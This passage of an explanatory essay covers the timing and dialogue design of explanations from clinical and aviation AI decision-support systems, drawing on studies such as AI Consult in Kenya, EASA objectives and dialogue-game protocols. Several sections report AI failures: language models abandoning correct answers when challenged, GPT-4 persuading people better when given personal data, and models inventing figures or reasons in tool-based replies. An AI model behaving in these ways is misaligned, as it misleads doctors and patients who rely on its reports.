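| Checking it | 300 s | 10 s |
| Acting | 60 s | 8 s |
| Left over | 118 s | 0 s |

People typically read plain English at 240 words a minute, or four words a second. The 82-word sepsis alert takes about 20 seconds to read, which leaves the doctor almost two minutes for follow-up questions. The controller has five seconds, enough to read 20 words, or one line such as "Turn the northbound aircraft left because a third aircraft is climbing into its path."

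The step-by-step explanations that Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists averaged 189 words. Reading one takes about 47 seconds. Hearing it at 150 words a minute, a normal speaking rate, takes about 76 seconds, and a listener can't skip to the important part. The doctor would have time to read or hear the explanation, but the controller would run out of time before the end.

Shortening the text may save less time than speeding up the other stages. Detection takes ten seconds only if the software recalculates the risk whenever a nurse enters new readings. If it recalculated once an hour, a deteriorating patient would wait 30 minutes on average before an alert appeared. The 90 seconds for noticing is an average, and a doctor busy with another patient might take four minutes. That would overrun the budget by half a minute unless treatment began while the lactate test was running. A hospital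 should measure how long its alerts take in practice and plan for the slow ones.

Estimates based on reading speed also leave out the time people spend thinking. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and chose again. Compared with a suggestion alone, their second choice took 1.9 times as long when the software highlighted the important inputs, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written description. If the same ratio held for a doctor who needs ten seconds to consider a score alone, a written explanation could raise that to 40 seconds. People took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice, so errors that the person and the AI share are likely to get the least scrutiny.

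### Computing the explanation in time

Some explanations take longer to compute than to read. Exact Shapley shares require the model's output for every possible group of inputs. Twenty inputs form 2²⁰ groups, or about a million. If each run of the model takes a millisecond, the calculation takes 17 minutes, and the doctor's deadline has passed by then. Each extra input doubles the work, so 30 inputs would take 12 days. Developers have four main ways around this, and each has a drawback.

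If the model consists of decision trees, as many hospital risk models do, an algorithm called TreeSHAP can get exact shares by working through the branches instead of the groups. The work grows roughly with

number of trees × leaves per tree × depth²

where the leaves are the end points of a tree and the depth is the longest chain of questions in it. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of five, that is 400,000 simple steps, which a computer can finish in milliseconds. The method doesn't work for other kinds of model. Its most common version also fills in the missing inputs from patient counts stored in the trees, so the hospital can't choose which patients to compare this one with.

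For other models, developers can train a neural network to predict the Shapley shares directly, as the FastSHAP method does. The network needs only one quick calculation per patient, but its answer is an approximation and may be poor for unusual patients. The hospital can check how far off the quick answers were by running the slow calculation overnight on a sample of the day's alerts. The developers have to retrain the network after every update to the main model.

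Software can also compute answers before anyone asks. For example, once a patient's risk passes 15%, it could run the model with 15 different lactate values, which takes 15 milliseconds, and have the counterfactual ready when the risk reaches the alert threshold. Stored answers go out of date as soon as a nurse enters a new reading, so the software has to discard them when any input changes. They also cover only the questions that the developers expected.

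The last option is an estimate that improves while time remains. The software switches the inputs from average to actual values in a random order, notes how much each switch changes the risk, and repeats this with new orders. With 20 inputs, one order takes 21 runs of the model, so 100 orders take about two seconds. If lactate's contribution typically varies by eight points from one order to the next, its average after 100 orders has a standard error of 0.8 points. Halving that error takes four times as many orders, or about eight seconds. The main reasons could change places while the doctor is reading them, so the software should wait to show them until the gaps between them are clearly larger than the error, and then keep the display fixed.

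Most of a language model's delay comes from generating text, and any reasoning before the answer adds to it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda chose GPT-4o for its speed, which it decided mattered more than the better answers a reasoning model might give to hard questions. The tool still slowed down badly when many clinicians used it at once. Penda discovered this only by watching clinicians at work, and then rewrote the code to bring the average response time under three seconds.

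### EASA's timing objectives and the Madrid simulations

EASA's concept paper has two objectives on timing. Developers should define when an explanation will be available, taking into account the urgency of the situation, the user's needs and the effect on the operation. They should also let the user ask for an explanation, or for more detail, when needed.

Before the operation, users learn in training how a system works, which helps them interpret its behaviour later. EASA calls this "latent explainability". During the operation, the guidance is to inform users before an action that affects how the operation proceeds. For example, the crew should know before a system lowers the aircraft's undercarriage, because the change affects the aircraft's performance and might startle them. Information on longer-term strategy can come while the system is acting. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees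 "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation and would leave the explanation until afterwards.

These recommendations are compatible if developers separate the announcement of an action from the reasons for it. They seem to conflict because the most urgent actions are often the ones a crew most needs to know about in advance. But an announcement such as "Undercarriage coming down" takes only a second to hear, and the reasons can wait until the aircraft is safe.

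The designer can set a default amount of detail, the user can choose it, or the system can adjust it to the situation. Each option has a weakness. For example, a controller who chooses a full display on a quiet morning may be unable to cope with it at peak traffic, and a display that simplifies itself under pressure changes its appearance when the controller has the least time to adapt. In its paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks only that the level of explanation fit the safety and operational context, so developers have to decide by testing.

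The European project TAPAS did some of that testing with air traffic controllers in Madrid. According to *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, an article from the EU's research information service CORDIS, the project built two prototypes that explained decisions as the system made them. Controllers from the Spanish provider ENAIRE, trainers and industry representatives tried them in real-time simulations. The two tasks were managing traffic flow and capacity, and detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft. Only the second is safety-critical. The researchers varied the amount of traffic and how much of the work the software did.

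José Manuel Cordero, who coordinated the project, compared the results to chess, where some moves need no explanation and others need a lot. Cordero said that beyond a certain point, exhaustive explanations became too complex to add anything, and that users had to trust the underlying logic. The article reports "impressive user acceptance" but gives no figures for acceptance, accuracy or response times. The simulations therefore support limiting detail, but they don't show where the limit lies or whether the explanations helped controllers catch errors.

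### Collision avoidance, where pilots obey first

The airborne collision-avoidance system on airliners gives pilots almost no explanation when the danger is most urgent. It uses radio replies from nearby aircraft to estimate how soon they will come closest. It usually alerts the crew to the other aircraft first. If the danger grows, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, it sounds a command such as "Climb, climb" and shows the required rate of climb on a display. Pilots should respond within about five seconds, even if an air traffic controller has told them otherwise, unless the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft.

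Pilots obey immediately partly because there is no time for discussion, and partly because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate. If one commands a climb, the other commands a descent. A pilot who stops to question the command, or does the opposite, removes the protection for both crews.

On 1 July 2002, a controller told a Russian passenger jet over Überlingen, in southern Germany, to descend moments before the jet's collision-avoidance system commanded a climb. Its crew kept descending. The crew of an approaching cargo jet followed their own system's command to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Investigators found that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction took priority. Clear rules and training could have fixed that problem, but a longer explanation in the cockpit would not have.

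The arrangement works because the task is narrow, engineers have tested the system extensively, and following an unnecessary command usually causes little more than a brief change of height. By contrast, a sepsis alert at 40% is wrong more often than right, and needless antibiotics can do harm. Designers who want people to obey a system at once need to show, before anyone uses it, that its advice justifies immediate obedience.

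### When to interrupt: AI Consult in Kenya

Most decisions leave more time than that, and the designer has to decide which advice is worth an interruption. Penda tried several answers. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians pressed a button when they wanted feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background and checks the record whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication. It then shows one of three colours:

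- Green is a tick that means the tool has found no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they don't have to follow the advice.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often told the patient what would happen next and found it awkward to change the plan. Checking too early also caused problems in testing. Acknowledging a red alert about one field triggered a check of the next, half-written field, which could produce another red alert, and so on. The green tick was also necessary, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

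To test AI Consult, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to it. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

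The alerts did little by themselves in the first month, when clinicians with the tool left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as those without it. Penda then introduced coaching, champions at each clinic and individual feedback. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Clinicians also learned to avoid mistakes, and the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Red alerts still interrupted about a third of visits, and some clinicians complained of too many prompts.

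The median visit was longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). The physicians judged written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so part of the apparent improvement may be better documentation. Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how many patients still felt unwell about a week later (3.8% against 4.3%). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

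A later trial measured patients' outcomes more carefully. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 Penda clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, which suggests the extra time in the earlier study was avoidable.

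Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in 28% of cases. A pop-up can make a clinician stop and look, but it evidently does much less to change what they do. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier study relied on coaching, so a hospital that buys only the software should expect results closer to the trial's.

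### Asking for the person's judgment first

People who see advice at once may never form an opinion of their own. Evidence is mixed on whether a human-first workflow, in which people make a judgment before seeing the advice, prevents this. Xu and colleagues found that people deferred less with this workflow but were similarly accurate.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found that the human-first order increased over-reliance. In the study, 300 people judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, and the AI was wrong about four of the students. People who recorded their own answer first had about 1.6 times the odds of ending up agreeing with the AI when it was wrong (p = .001). They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

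The researchers suggest that people who had put effort into a case were more open to advice about it. The participants had nothing at stake and never learned which answers were right, so professionals might behave differently. In an earlier study that Spillner and colleagues cite, veterinary radiologists who gave their own opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI.

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't stop people from abandoning it. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people about meal planning for diabetes, first without help, then with an AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of further support. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who had answered correctly on their own switched to a wrong answer 94 times out of 203. Two kinds of support, having the AI ask people questions and having people enter their own confidence,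 were meant to prompt reflection. Neither significantly improved accuracy, though with 18 people in each group the study could have missed a modest benefit. Displaying the AI's confidence did improve accuracy (p = .004).

### What time pressure does

The order of steps may matter more when people are in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, some saw them after giving an answer, some had no help, and some got a random mixture. Two on-screen timers, one for the whole session and one for each puzzle, created the time pressure.

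In the larger experiment, with 316 people, those under time pressure relied too much on advice that came first and answered faster with it than with the other kinds of help. This pattern did not appear without the timers. In an experiment with 159 people who alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, behaviour changed when the time pressure began, and the new behaviour mostly continued after it ended. Doctors who learn to use an alert during a rush might keep taking the same shortcuts when they have more time.

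People who over-relied more on the AI in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second. Swaroop and colleagues suggest using early over-reliance to identify people who tend to accept wrong advice, and slowing down only them. But without time pressure, people followed advice more readily when they saw it on only some puzzles than when they saw it on all of them, so a system that adapts by withholding some advice could make people rely more on the rest.

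Good advice still helps under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested AI support for pathology, the study of diseased tissue. Participants generally did better with the AI, and a time limit hurt their performance less when they had its help. But when they followed wrong advice, the damage seemed greater under the time limit. The paper notes that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown clock.

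### Pauses, counter-arguments and partial explanations

Another approach is to slow people down only when they are likely to make a mistake. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this on laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. They answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

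Doctors' trust in the AI strongly affected their next decision. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then changed what the AI displayed according to the latest trust rating. When trust was above eight, the AI added one or two reasons its answer might be wrong. In those moments, this reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%, depending on the task. When trust was below five, the AI added reasons in favour of its answer, which reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%. Showing either kind of explanation every time was less effective, and always showing the supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate.

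On the science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before giving a final answer also reduced over-reliance. Showing people with low trust a ten-second message that the AI was thinking made little difference. The message was also untrue, since the AI did no extra reasoning, and a hospital shouldn't use a message like that even if it worked. Delay may also partly explain the other results, because people who got supporting explanations had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

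These experiments were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each group, and they depended on information that a hospital rarely has. Doctors on a ward don't rate their trust after every alert, and may not learn for days whether a patient had sepsis. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour but couldn't do so accurately enough. A hospital could instead use the patient's record to decide when to show the counter-argument. If the record mentions a recent seizure, the alert can add that seizures also raise lactate, regardless of how much the doctor trusts the system.

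Designers can also leave out part of an explanation so that people have to complete the reasoning themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two studies of this, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. All of them saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. People who enjoy demanding thought gained most from explanations. In both tasks people could check the answer themselves, so there was little reason to leave anything out. A partial explanation makes more sense when a full one would take too long to read.

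All these measures use up time and goodwill. A ten-second pause takes less than 2% of a ten-minute decision but a third of a 30-second one. A doctor who gets 40 alerts a day would lose nearly seven minutes a day to these pauses. Spillner and colleagues note that an earlier human-first design lowered people's reported trust in the AI, and Chen and colleagues thought that the extra scrutiny in their reflective conditions had done the same. Lower trust may be appropriate if the system is often wrong, but people who find a tool tiresome will look for ways to bypass it.

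### Ordering the steps on the ward

A strict human-first workflow can't begin with a sepsis alert, because the alert reveals what the system has found. The hospital can collect an independent judgment earlier by having nurses record how worried they are each time they enter a patient's vital signs. This takes a few seconds, and the doctor can then compare the nurse's rating with the system's score.

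When the alert appears, the doctor should be able to order the new lactate test with a single tap. The test takes about five minutes, which gives the doctor time to examine the patient and note a provisional decision before the new result and score arrive, without adding any delay. The software should never lock the treatment order during this time, because a patient who is clearly very ill needs antibiotics at once. If the doctor dismisses the alert while the risk is still high, a short request for the reason is worth the interruption. If the doctor has already acted on the alert, no further pop-up is needed.

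## How to design the dialogue

The time budget for the sepsis alert leaves the doctor almost two minutes for follow-up questions. A longer alert would be a poor use of that time, because its designers can't know what this doctor will want to ask. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Tim Miller explains that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some alternative, which they often don't mention.

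On the ward, "Why is the risk 40%?" could mean any of these:

- Why 40%, when the average is 10%? The answer is the patient's lactate, breathing rate and blood pressure.
- Why now, when there was no alert an hour ago? The answer is whatever has changed since then, perhaps a breathing rate that rose from 19 to 26.
- Why this patient, when the one in the next bed looks worse? The answer compares the two patients' readings.
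- Why sepsis, when it could be heart failure? The sepsis model has no answer, because it doesn't score heart failure.

Miller also found that people want one or two causes rather than all that contributed, and that explaining works like a conversation, in which each person builds on what the other already knows. The next question therefore depends on the last answer. A doctor who learns that lactate is the main reason may ask when the nurse drew the sample, but would have little reason to ask that if it were blood pressure.

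### Matching questions to answers

*Questioning the AI* (Liao and colleagues, 2020) presents a bank of questions that users ask about AI systems, compiled with the help of interviews with 20 design practitioners. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) used that bank as its main guide in choosing seven questions for a chat interface, and paired each with a method of answering it. A similar list for the ward might look like this.

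| Question | Kind of answer | On the sepsis ward |
|---|---|---|
| Why this result? | Feature attribution | Lactate, breathing rate and blood pressure raised the risk most |
| Why not another result? | Counterfactual that the system selects | The alert would stop if the lactate were below 1.8 |
| What if this input were different? | The model's output with one input changed | 15% with a lactate of 1.4 |
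| What could change without altering the result? | Conditions that keep the result the same | Any lactate of 1.8 or more, with the other readings unchanged |
| What does this term mean? | Definition | What lactate is and why it rises |
| How much exactly? | The number behind a word | "Fast breathing" is 26 breaths a minute |
| Is this value unusual? | Comparison with other patients | The range of lactate results on the ward |
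| Where did this value come from? | Entry in the record | A blood sample drawn at 01:10 |
| How often is this score right? | Results for past patients | The share of patients with this score who had sepsis |
| What is missing from the score? | Statement of limits | Recent seizures, and how the patient looks |

The system has to calculate answers to the first four questions but can look up the rest. It is harder to work out which question the doctor has asked, since a bare "Why?" could match several rows. The system can ask what the doctor means, but that takes time. MYCIN printed its interpretation of WHY before answering, which is still a good solution because the doctor can see at once if the interpretation is wrong.

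### A dialogue protocol in full

A dialogue move is one permitted step in an exchange, such as asking why, challenging, answering or conceding. A protocol is the set of rules for who may make which move, and when. *A Proof of Concept on Dialogue Games for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Stepin, Catala and Alonso-Moral, presents a protocol for systems that classify things using readable rules. It is short enough to give here in full.

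The system makes the first move by stating its conclusion, which the protocol calls a claim. The user and the system then take turns, one move at a time, and only the user may ask questions and only the system may answer them. The user can make six kinds of request. They can ask why the system reached its conclusion, why it did not reach a different one, what a term means, or what numbers lie behind a word such as "low". They can also ask for another explanation of either kind. For each kind of request, the system must either answer or admit that it can't, which makes twelve possible replies.

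| Previous move | System's reply | What the user may do next |
|---|---|---|
| The system's claim | None needed | Ask why, accept or reject |
| Why this? | Explanation | Ask why not another result, for numbers, for a definition or for another explanation; accept or reject |
| Why this? | Can't explain | Ask why not another result; accept or reject |
| Why not that? | Counterfactual | Ask why not a further result, for numbers, for a definition or for another counterfactual; accept or reject |
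| Why not that? | Can't explain | Ask why not a further result, or for another explanation of the claim; accept or reject |
| What numbers? or What does it mean? | Answer, or can't answer | Ask for numbers, for a definition, why not another result, or for another explanation of either kind; accept or reject |
| Another explanation of the claim? | New explanation | Ask for numbers, for a definition, why not another result, or for yet another explanation; accept or reject |
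| Another counterfactual? | New counterfactual | Ask for numbers, for a definition, why not another result, or for yet another counterfactual; accept or reject |
| Another of either kind? | None left | Ask for numbers, for a definition or why not another result; accept or reject |

The dialogue ends when the user accepts or rejects the claim, and the user may also leave at any point.

A longer account of the game, *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, adds rules that stop the exchange from repeating itself. While discussing one explanation, the user may ask for each definition and each set of numbers only once. They may ask about each rejected result once, but can keep requesting alternative explanations until the system runs out. In the paper's example, the system identifies a beer as a Blanche because its colour is pale and its bitterness is low. The user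 asks what bitterness means, then why the beer isn't a stout. The system replies that the beer would be a stout if its colour were black and its bitterness high. When the user asks how high, the system gives a range from 47 to 250.

The system ranks its explanations by relevance and gives the most relevant one first. If the user asks for another, the system drops the first from its record of explanations that satisfied them. That makes sense for beer, where several explanations may be equally good. On a hospital ward, it would let doctors keep asking until a reason they were comfortable with replaced the main one. A medical system should keep the first explanation on the screen and add further reasons to it.

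Stepin and colleagues collected 60 dialogues from people who chose to discuss a basketball player's position (14 people), a beer (37) or a patient's thyroid disease (9). The participants made 331 requests, an average of about 5.5 each. They asked for numbers 99 times, for a counterfactual 76 times, for a definition 62 times, for the reasons behind the claim 57 times and for another counterfactual 37 times. A menu that offered only "Why?" would have left out more than four-fifths of these requests.

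Of the people who asked for reasons, about 92% then accepted the system's conclusion about the player or the beer, and 56% did in the thyroid case. The system was always right, though nobody had told the participants. The study therefore can't show whether the dialogue would have helped people reject a wrong answer, and it had no comparison group without dialogue. Some participants wanted to reread earlier explanations or see charts, and one couldn't tell the request for numbers from the request for a definition.

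### The sepsis alert as a dialogue

The Santiago game lacks some moves that a doctor needs. The user can't dispute a piece of data, give the system new information or test a value of their own choosing. The only verdicts are accept and reject, but a doctor may want to wait for a test result before giving either. The transcript below adds the missing moves and keeps the alternating turns, with the system making the odd-numbered moves.

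| Move | Label | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim | The system puts the risk of sepsis at 40%, above the alert threshold of 20%, and recommends repeating the lactate test. |
| 2 | Request for reasons | The doctor asks why the risk is so far above the ward average. |
| 3 | Factual explanation | The system lists a lactate of 3.4, a breathing rate of 26 and blood pressure of 98/54. |
| 4 | Challenge to an input | The doctor objects that the lactate result is nine hours old. |
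| 5 | Partial concession | The system confirms that the nurse drew the sample at 01:10 and accepts that the level may have changed. It keeps the score at 40% because it has no newer result. |
| 6 | What-if question | The doctor asks what the risk would be with a normal lactate. |
| 7 | Counterfactual explanation | The system gives 15%, which is below the threshold, for a lactate of 1.4 and no other changes. |
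| 8 | Request for advice | The doctor asks whether to wait for a new result before treating. |
| 9 | Conditional proposal | The system recommends waiting if the bedside analyser is free, and treating first if the result will be slow. |
| 10 | Decision to postpone | The doctor orders a new lactate test and leaves the alert open. |
| 11 | Acknowledgement | The system repeats the order with the patient's name and confirms that it will recalculate the risk when the result arrives. |

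Move 5 is the easiest to get wrong. A system that ignored the doctor's objection would be useless in the conversation. But although the doctor is right about the age of the result, they have not yet offered a better one, so any lower score the system gave in response would be made up.

The 15% in move 7 comes from rerunning the model and is not evidence that this patient's lactate is normal. But because it is below the threshold, the doctor knows that a new test could change the decision.

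The exchange also has to fit the time available. If the doctor takes five seconds to choose each of four questions from a menu and eight seconds to read each reply, moves 2 to 9 take 52 of the 118 seconds left over. Typing each question instead, at ten words per question and 40 words a minute, takes 15 seconds and raises the total to 92. One misunderstood question could then use up most of the remaining 26 seconds.

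### Acknowledging, repairing and keeping quiet

EASA's concept paper sets nine objectives on communication (HF-08 to HF-16), which deal mainly with misunderstandings. The first two concern systems that collaborate with a user on a shared goal, which goes beyond plain decision support. Such a system should propose alternative solutions and support its own position (HF-08). It should also let the user change who does what (HF-09). For example, a busy pilot might ask it to run a single check, or to handle communications for the rest of the flight.

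Objectives HF-10 to HF-15 apply when people talk to the system in ordinary speech. The system should acknowledge how it has interpreted the user's request (HF-10), so that the user can spot a mistake. Move 11 in the transcript serves this purpose. If the doctor said only "repeat it" and the system ordered another white cell count by mistake, reading the order back would expose the error before anyone drew the wrong sample.

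EASA distinguishes two kinds of communication failure. In a misunderstanding, the listener doesn't get the literal meaning, perhaps because the radio cut out. In a misinterpretation, the listener gets the literal meaning but wrongly infers what was left unstated. The system should notify users who may have misunderstood it (HF-11), which requires monitoring their actions as well as their replies. It should also detect likely misinterpretations (HF-12). Signs of these include several similar requests in a short time, or a user correcting an action just after the system has carried it out.

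After confirming a problem, the system should fix it (HF-13). It can repeat the message with emphasis on the part that went wrong, ask what the user meant, add context or switch from sound to a display. Repeating the message won't help if the system misunderstood the question. For example, a doctor who asks "How old is it?" and hears the patient's age needs a different answer.

The system should also avoid interfering with other conversations and tasks (HF-14). It should take turns, leave pauses and stay silent when the user asks it to, although it may interrupt with a more urgent message. A spoken sepsis alert should therefore wait while the doctor is discussing something routine with a patient, if the screen can show the alert in the meantime. If the patient's blood pressure collapses, the system should interrupt.

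Under HF-15, the system should tell users what it can and can't do. EASA reasons that people can expect too much of a system that speaks like a human. A doctor who has just had a fluent conversation with the system about lactate could easily assume that it also knows about the seizure.

The last of the nine, HF-16, deals with fixed phraseology, in which users speak in set phrases like those pilots and controllers use on the radio. The phrases should be easy to learn and apply. A fixed message makes clear the quantity, its value, any qualifier and how the listener should acknowledge it. "Lactate, 3.4, drawn 01:10" follows this pattern and leaves little to interpret. But users have to remember the permitted words and their order, and they can't easily ask anything the designers didn't foresee.

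Free-form speech requires no such learning and lets people ask for clarification in their own words, but it gives both sides more chances to misunderstand each other. The best choice probably depends on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. A doctor loses a few seconds if the system misinterprets a question, but a patient may get the wrong drug if it misinterprets an order. A hospital could therefore accept questions in free-form speech and require a button or a fixed phrase for orders.

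### From menus to language models

The simplest explanation dialogue is a menu. The user picks a question, the software runs the matching calculation, and a template presents the result. Mindlin and colleagues chose this design because each question leads to exactly one kind of answer, so the system can't misinterpret the question. They estimated that a free-text system would need to process around 40,000 phrases for each new dataset.

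TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues described in 2023, lets users type questions in free text. A language model translates each question into a command in a small formal language, and ordinary software carries out the command and fills in a template. In an evaluation based on disease prediction, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use it over a point-and-click alternative. This result measures their preference and gives little evidence of whether they understood the prediction model better.

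Another design lets the language model write the reply as well, using results from other software. On the ward it would work like this:

1. The doctor types "What if the lactate's fine?"
2. The language model selects a tool that reruns the sepsis model, and fills in a lactate of 1.4.
3. The sepsis model returns 15%.
4. The language model puts the result into a sentence.

Errors can occur at every step except the third. Many laboratories treat lactate values up to about 2 as normal, so the language model might fill in 2.0 instead of 1.4. The sepsis model would then return about 22%, and the alert would stand. The doctor would get the opposite answer without knowing why. The language model might also produce a figure without using the tool or, in the last step, add a reason that the sepsis model never used. The risk is greatest when no tool fits the question. If the doctor asks whether antibiotics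 would help this patient, the language model can answer from general medical knowledge, and the doctor may mistake the answer for the sepsis model's finding.

Designers can expose or block most of these errors. The reply should state the value the system used, as in "15% with a lactate of 1.4". Software should check every number in the reply, as it should when a language model narrates a score. The display can mark general medical information as a separate kind of answer, and the language model needs the option of replying that it can't answer, which the Santiago system has for every request. The language model should also rerun the tool for each question instead of reusing earlier figures, in case a nurse has entered new readings.

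There is now an international recommendation for systems of this general kind. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, adopted Recommendation F.748.59 in December 2025 under the title *Framework and requirements for human-machine interaction-based explainable decision support system*. It responds to the spread of generative AI that answers expert questions without explaining the answers. The framework has eight modules:

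- real-time knowledge learning
- uncertainty detection
- reasoning and decision prediction
- explanation in natural language
- understanding of context
- understanding of the situation
- extraction of the situation's elements and the relations between them
- summarising and reporting

The ITU document then sets requirements for the interaction, covering summaries and reports with explanations, processing of user feedback, continuous learning, conversation in more than one medium, and different kinds of input and output. ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

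Giving uncertainty detection its own module is sensible, because a language model that also has to judge its own uncertainty may sound confident even when it should not. ITU intends user feedback to improve future answers, but this continuous learning is a problem in a hospital, because a model that keeps changing is no longer the one the hospital tested. It is safer to collect the feedback, correct the system periodically and test each new version before anyone uses it.

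### When the doctor and the system disagree

The system's response to a disagreement should depend on what information the doctor adds. If the doctor corrects a value that the model uses, the system should recalculate and show the old and new scores. If the doctor mentions something the model doesn't use, such as a seizure, the system should say that the score leaves it out, but it has no basis for calculating a new score. If the doctor disagrees without adding information, the system should give its main reason once, keep the score and leave the decision to the doctor.

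Two further objectives in EASA's paper support the same conclusion. In complex situations, a collaborating system should be able to argue for a better plan than the user's, but also to process a rejection and act on it. When something has gone wrong, such as a system failure or an unexpected airspace closure, it should be able to act on the user's arguments. A system that keeps arguing after the user has decided meets neither objective very well.

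Language models have tended to change their answers too readily when challenged. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues challenged language models' answers to classification questions. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17% between the first answer and the last. Newer models may be steadier, but a hospital can easily check this by challenging correct answers without giving a reason. It can also take the score directly from the sepsis model, so that pressure in the conversation can't change the 40%. The language model could still weaken the message around the number, for example by agreeing that sepsis now seems unlikely.

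The opposite danger is a system that is too persuasive. Written explanations can persuade people to accept wrong advice, and a dialogue also lets the system answer each doubt as it comes up. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. A hospital system shouldn't tailor its arguments to a particular doctor, and developers shouldn't reward it for winning agreement. When a doctor challenges the score, the reply should include the strongest evidence for and against it.

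*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) goes further and proposes often leaving out the recommendation. It argues that people who receive a recommendation with reasons have little to do except accept or reject it. In Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", the person proposes possible answers and the system gives the evidence for and against each one. A doctor who suspected heart failure could ask for the evidence for and against it, then do the same for sepsis.

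One way to measure the evidence is to compare how common a sign is in patients with and without the condition:

weight of evidence = log [ P(sign | sepsis) / P(sign | no sepsis) ]

A positive weight supports sepsis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a high lactate is four times as common in ward patients with sepsis as in those without, fast breathing is three times as common, and a normal temperature is half as common. An average risk of 10% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4, 3 and ½ gives 6 to 9, which is a risk of 40%. The doctor would see two signs for sepsis and one against, and how strong each is relative to the others. The multiplication assumes that the signs occur independently within each group of patients, which is rarely exactly true.

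Le, Miller and colleagues tested this approach in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who received evidence for and against possible answers made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI, than people who received recommendations or explanations alone. They also under-relied on the AI slightly more than people who received recommendations, which is a disadvantage when the system is usually right.

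Evaluative AI also can't replace the alert, because nobody asks for evidence about a patient they aren't worried about. It could take over once the doctor is at the bedside, deciding between several explanations for the patient's condition. The hospital would need a model that covers all of those explanations, since the sepsis model has evidence only about sepsis. When the doctor has no time to compare explanations, a recommendation is more useful.

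### Trials of conversational explanation

Mindlin and colleagues tested whether asking questions helps people understand a model better than reading the same material in a report. They recruited 200 people online and analysed the results of 107. The model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed the answers for a set of people, then studied the model's predictions and explanations for other cases, and finally tried to guess the model's predictions for the original set. During the middle stage, 53 participants chose questions from a menu and 54 saw the answers to all the questions at once.

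The people who asked questions predicted the model significantly better at the end (p = .004). The published statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from this group would outscore one from the report group about 65% of the time. But the people who asked questions did not feel that they understood the model better, and they were no more confident in their final predictions.

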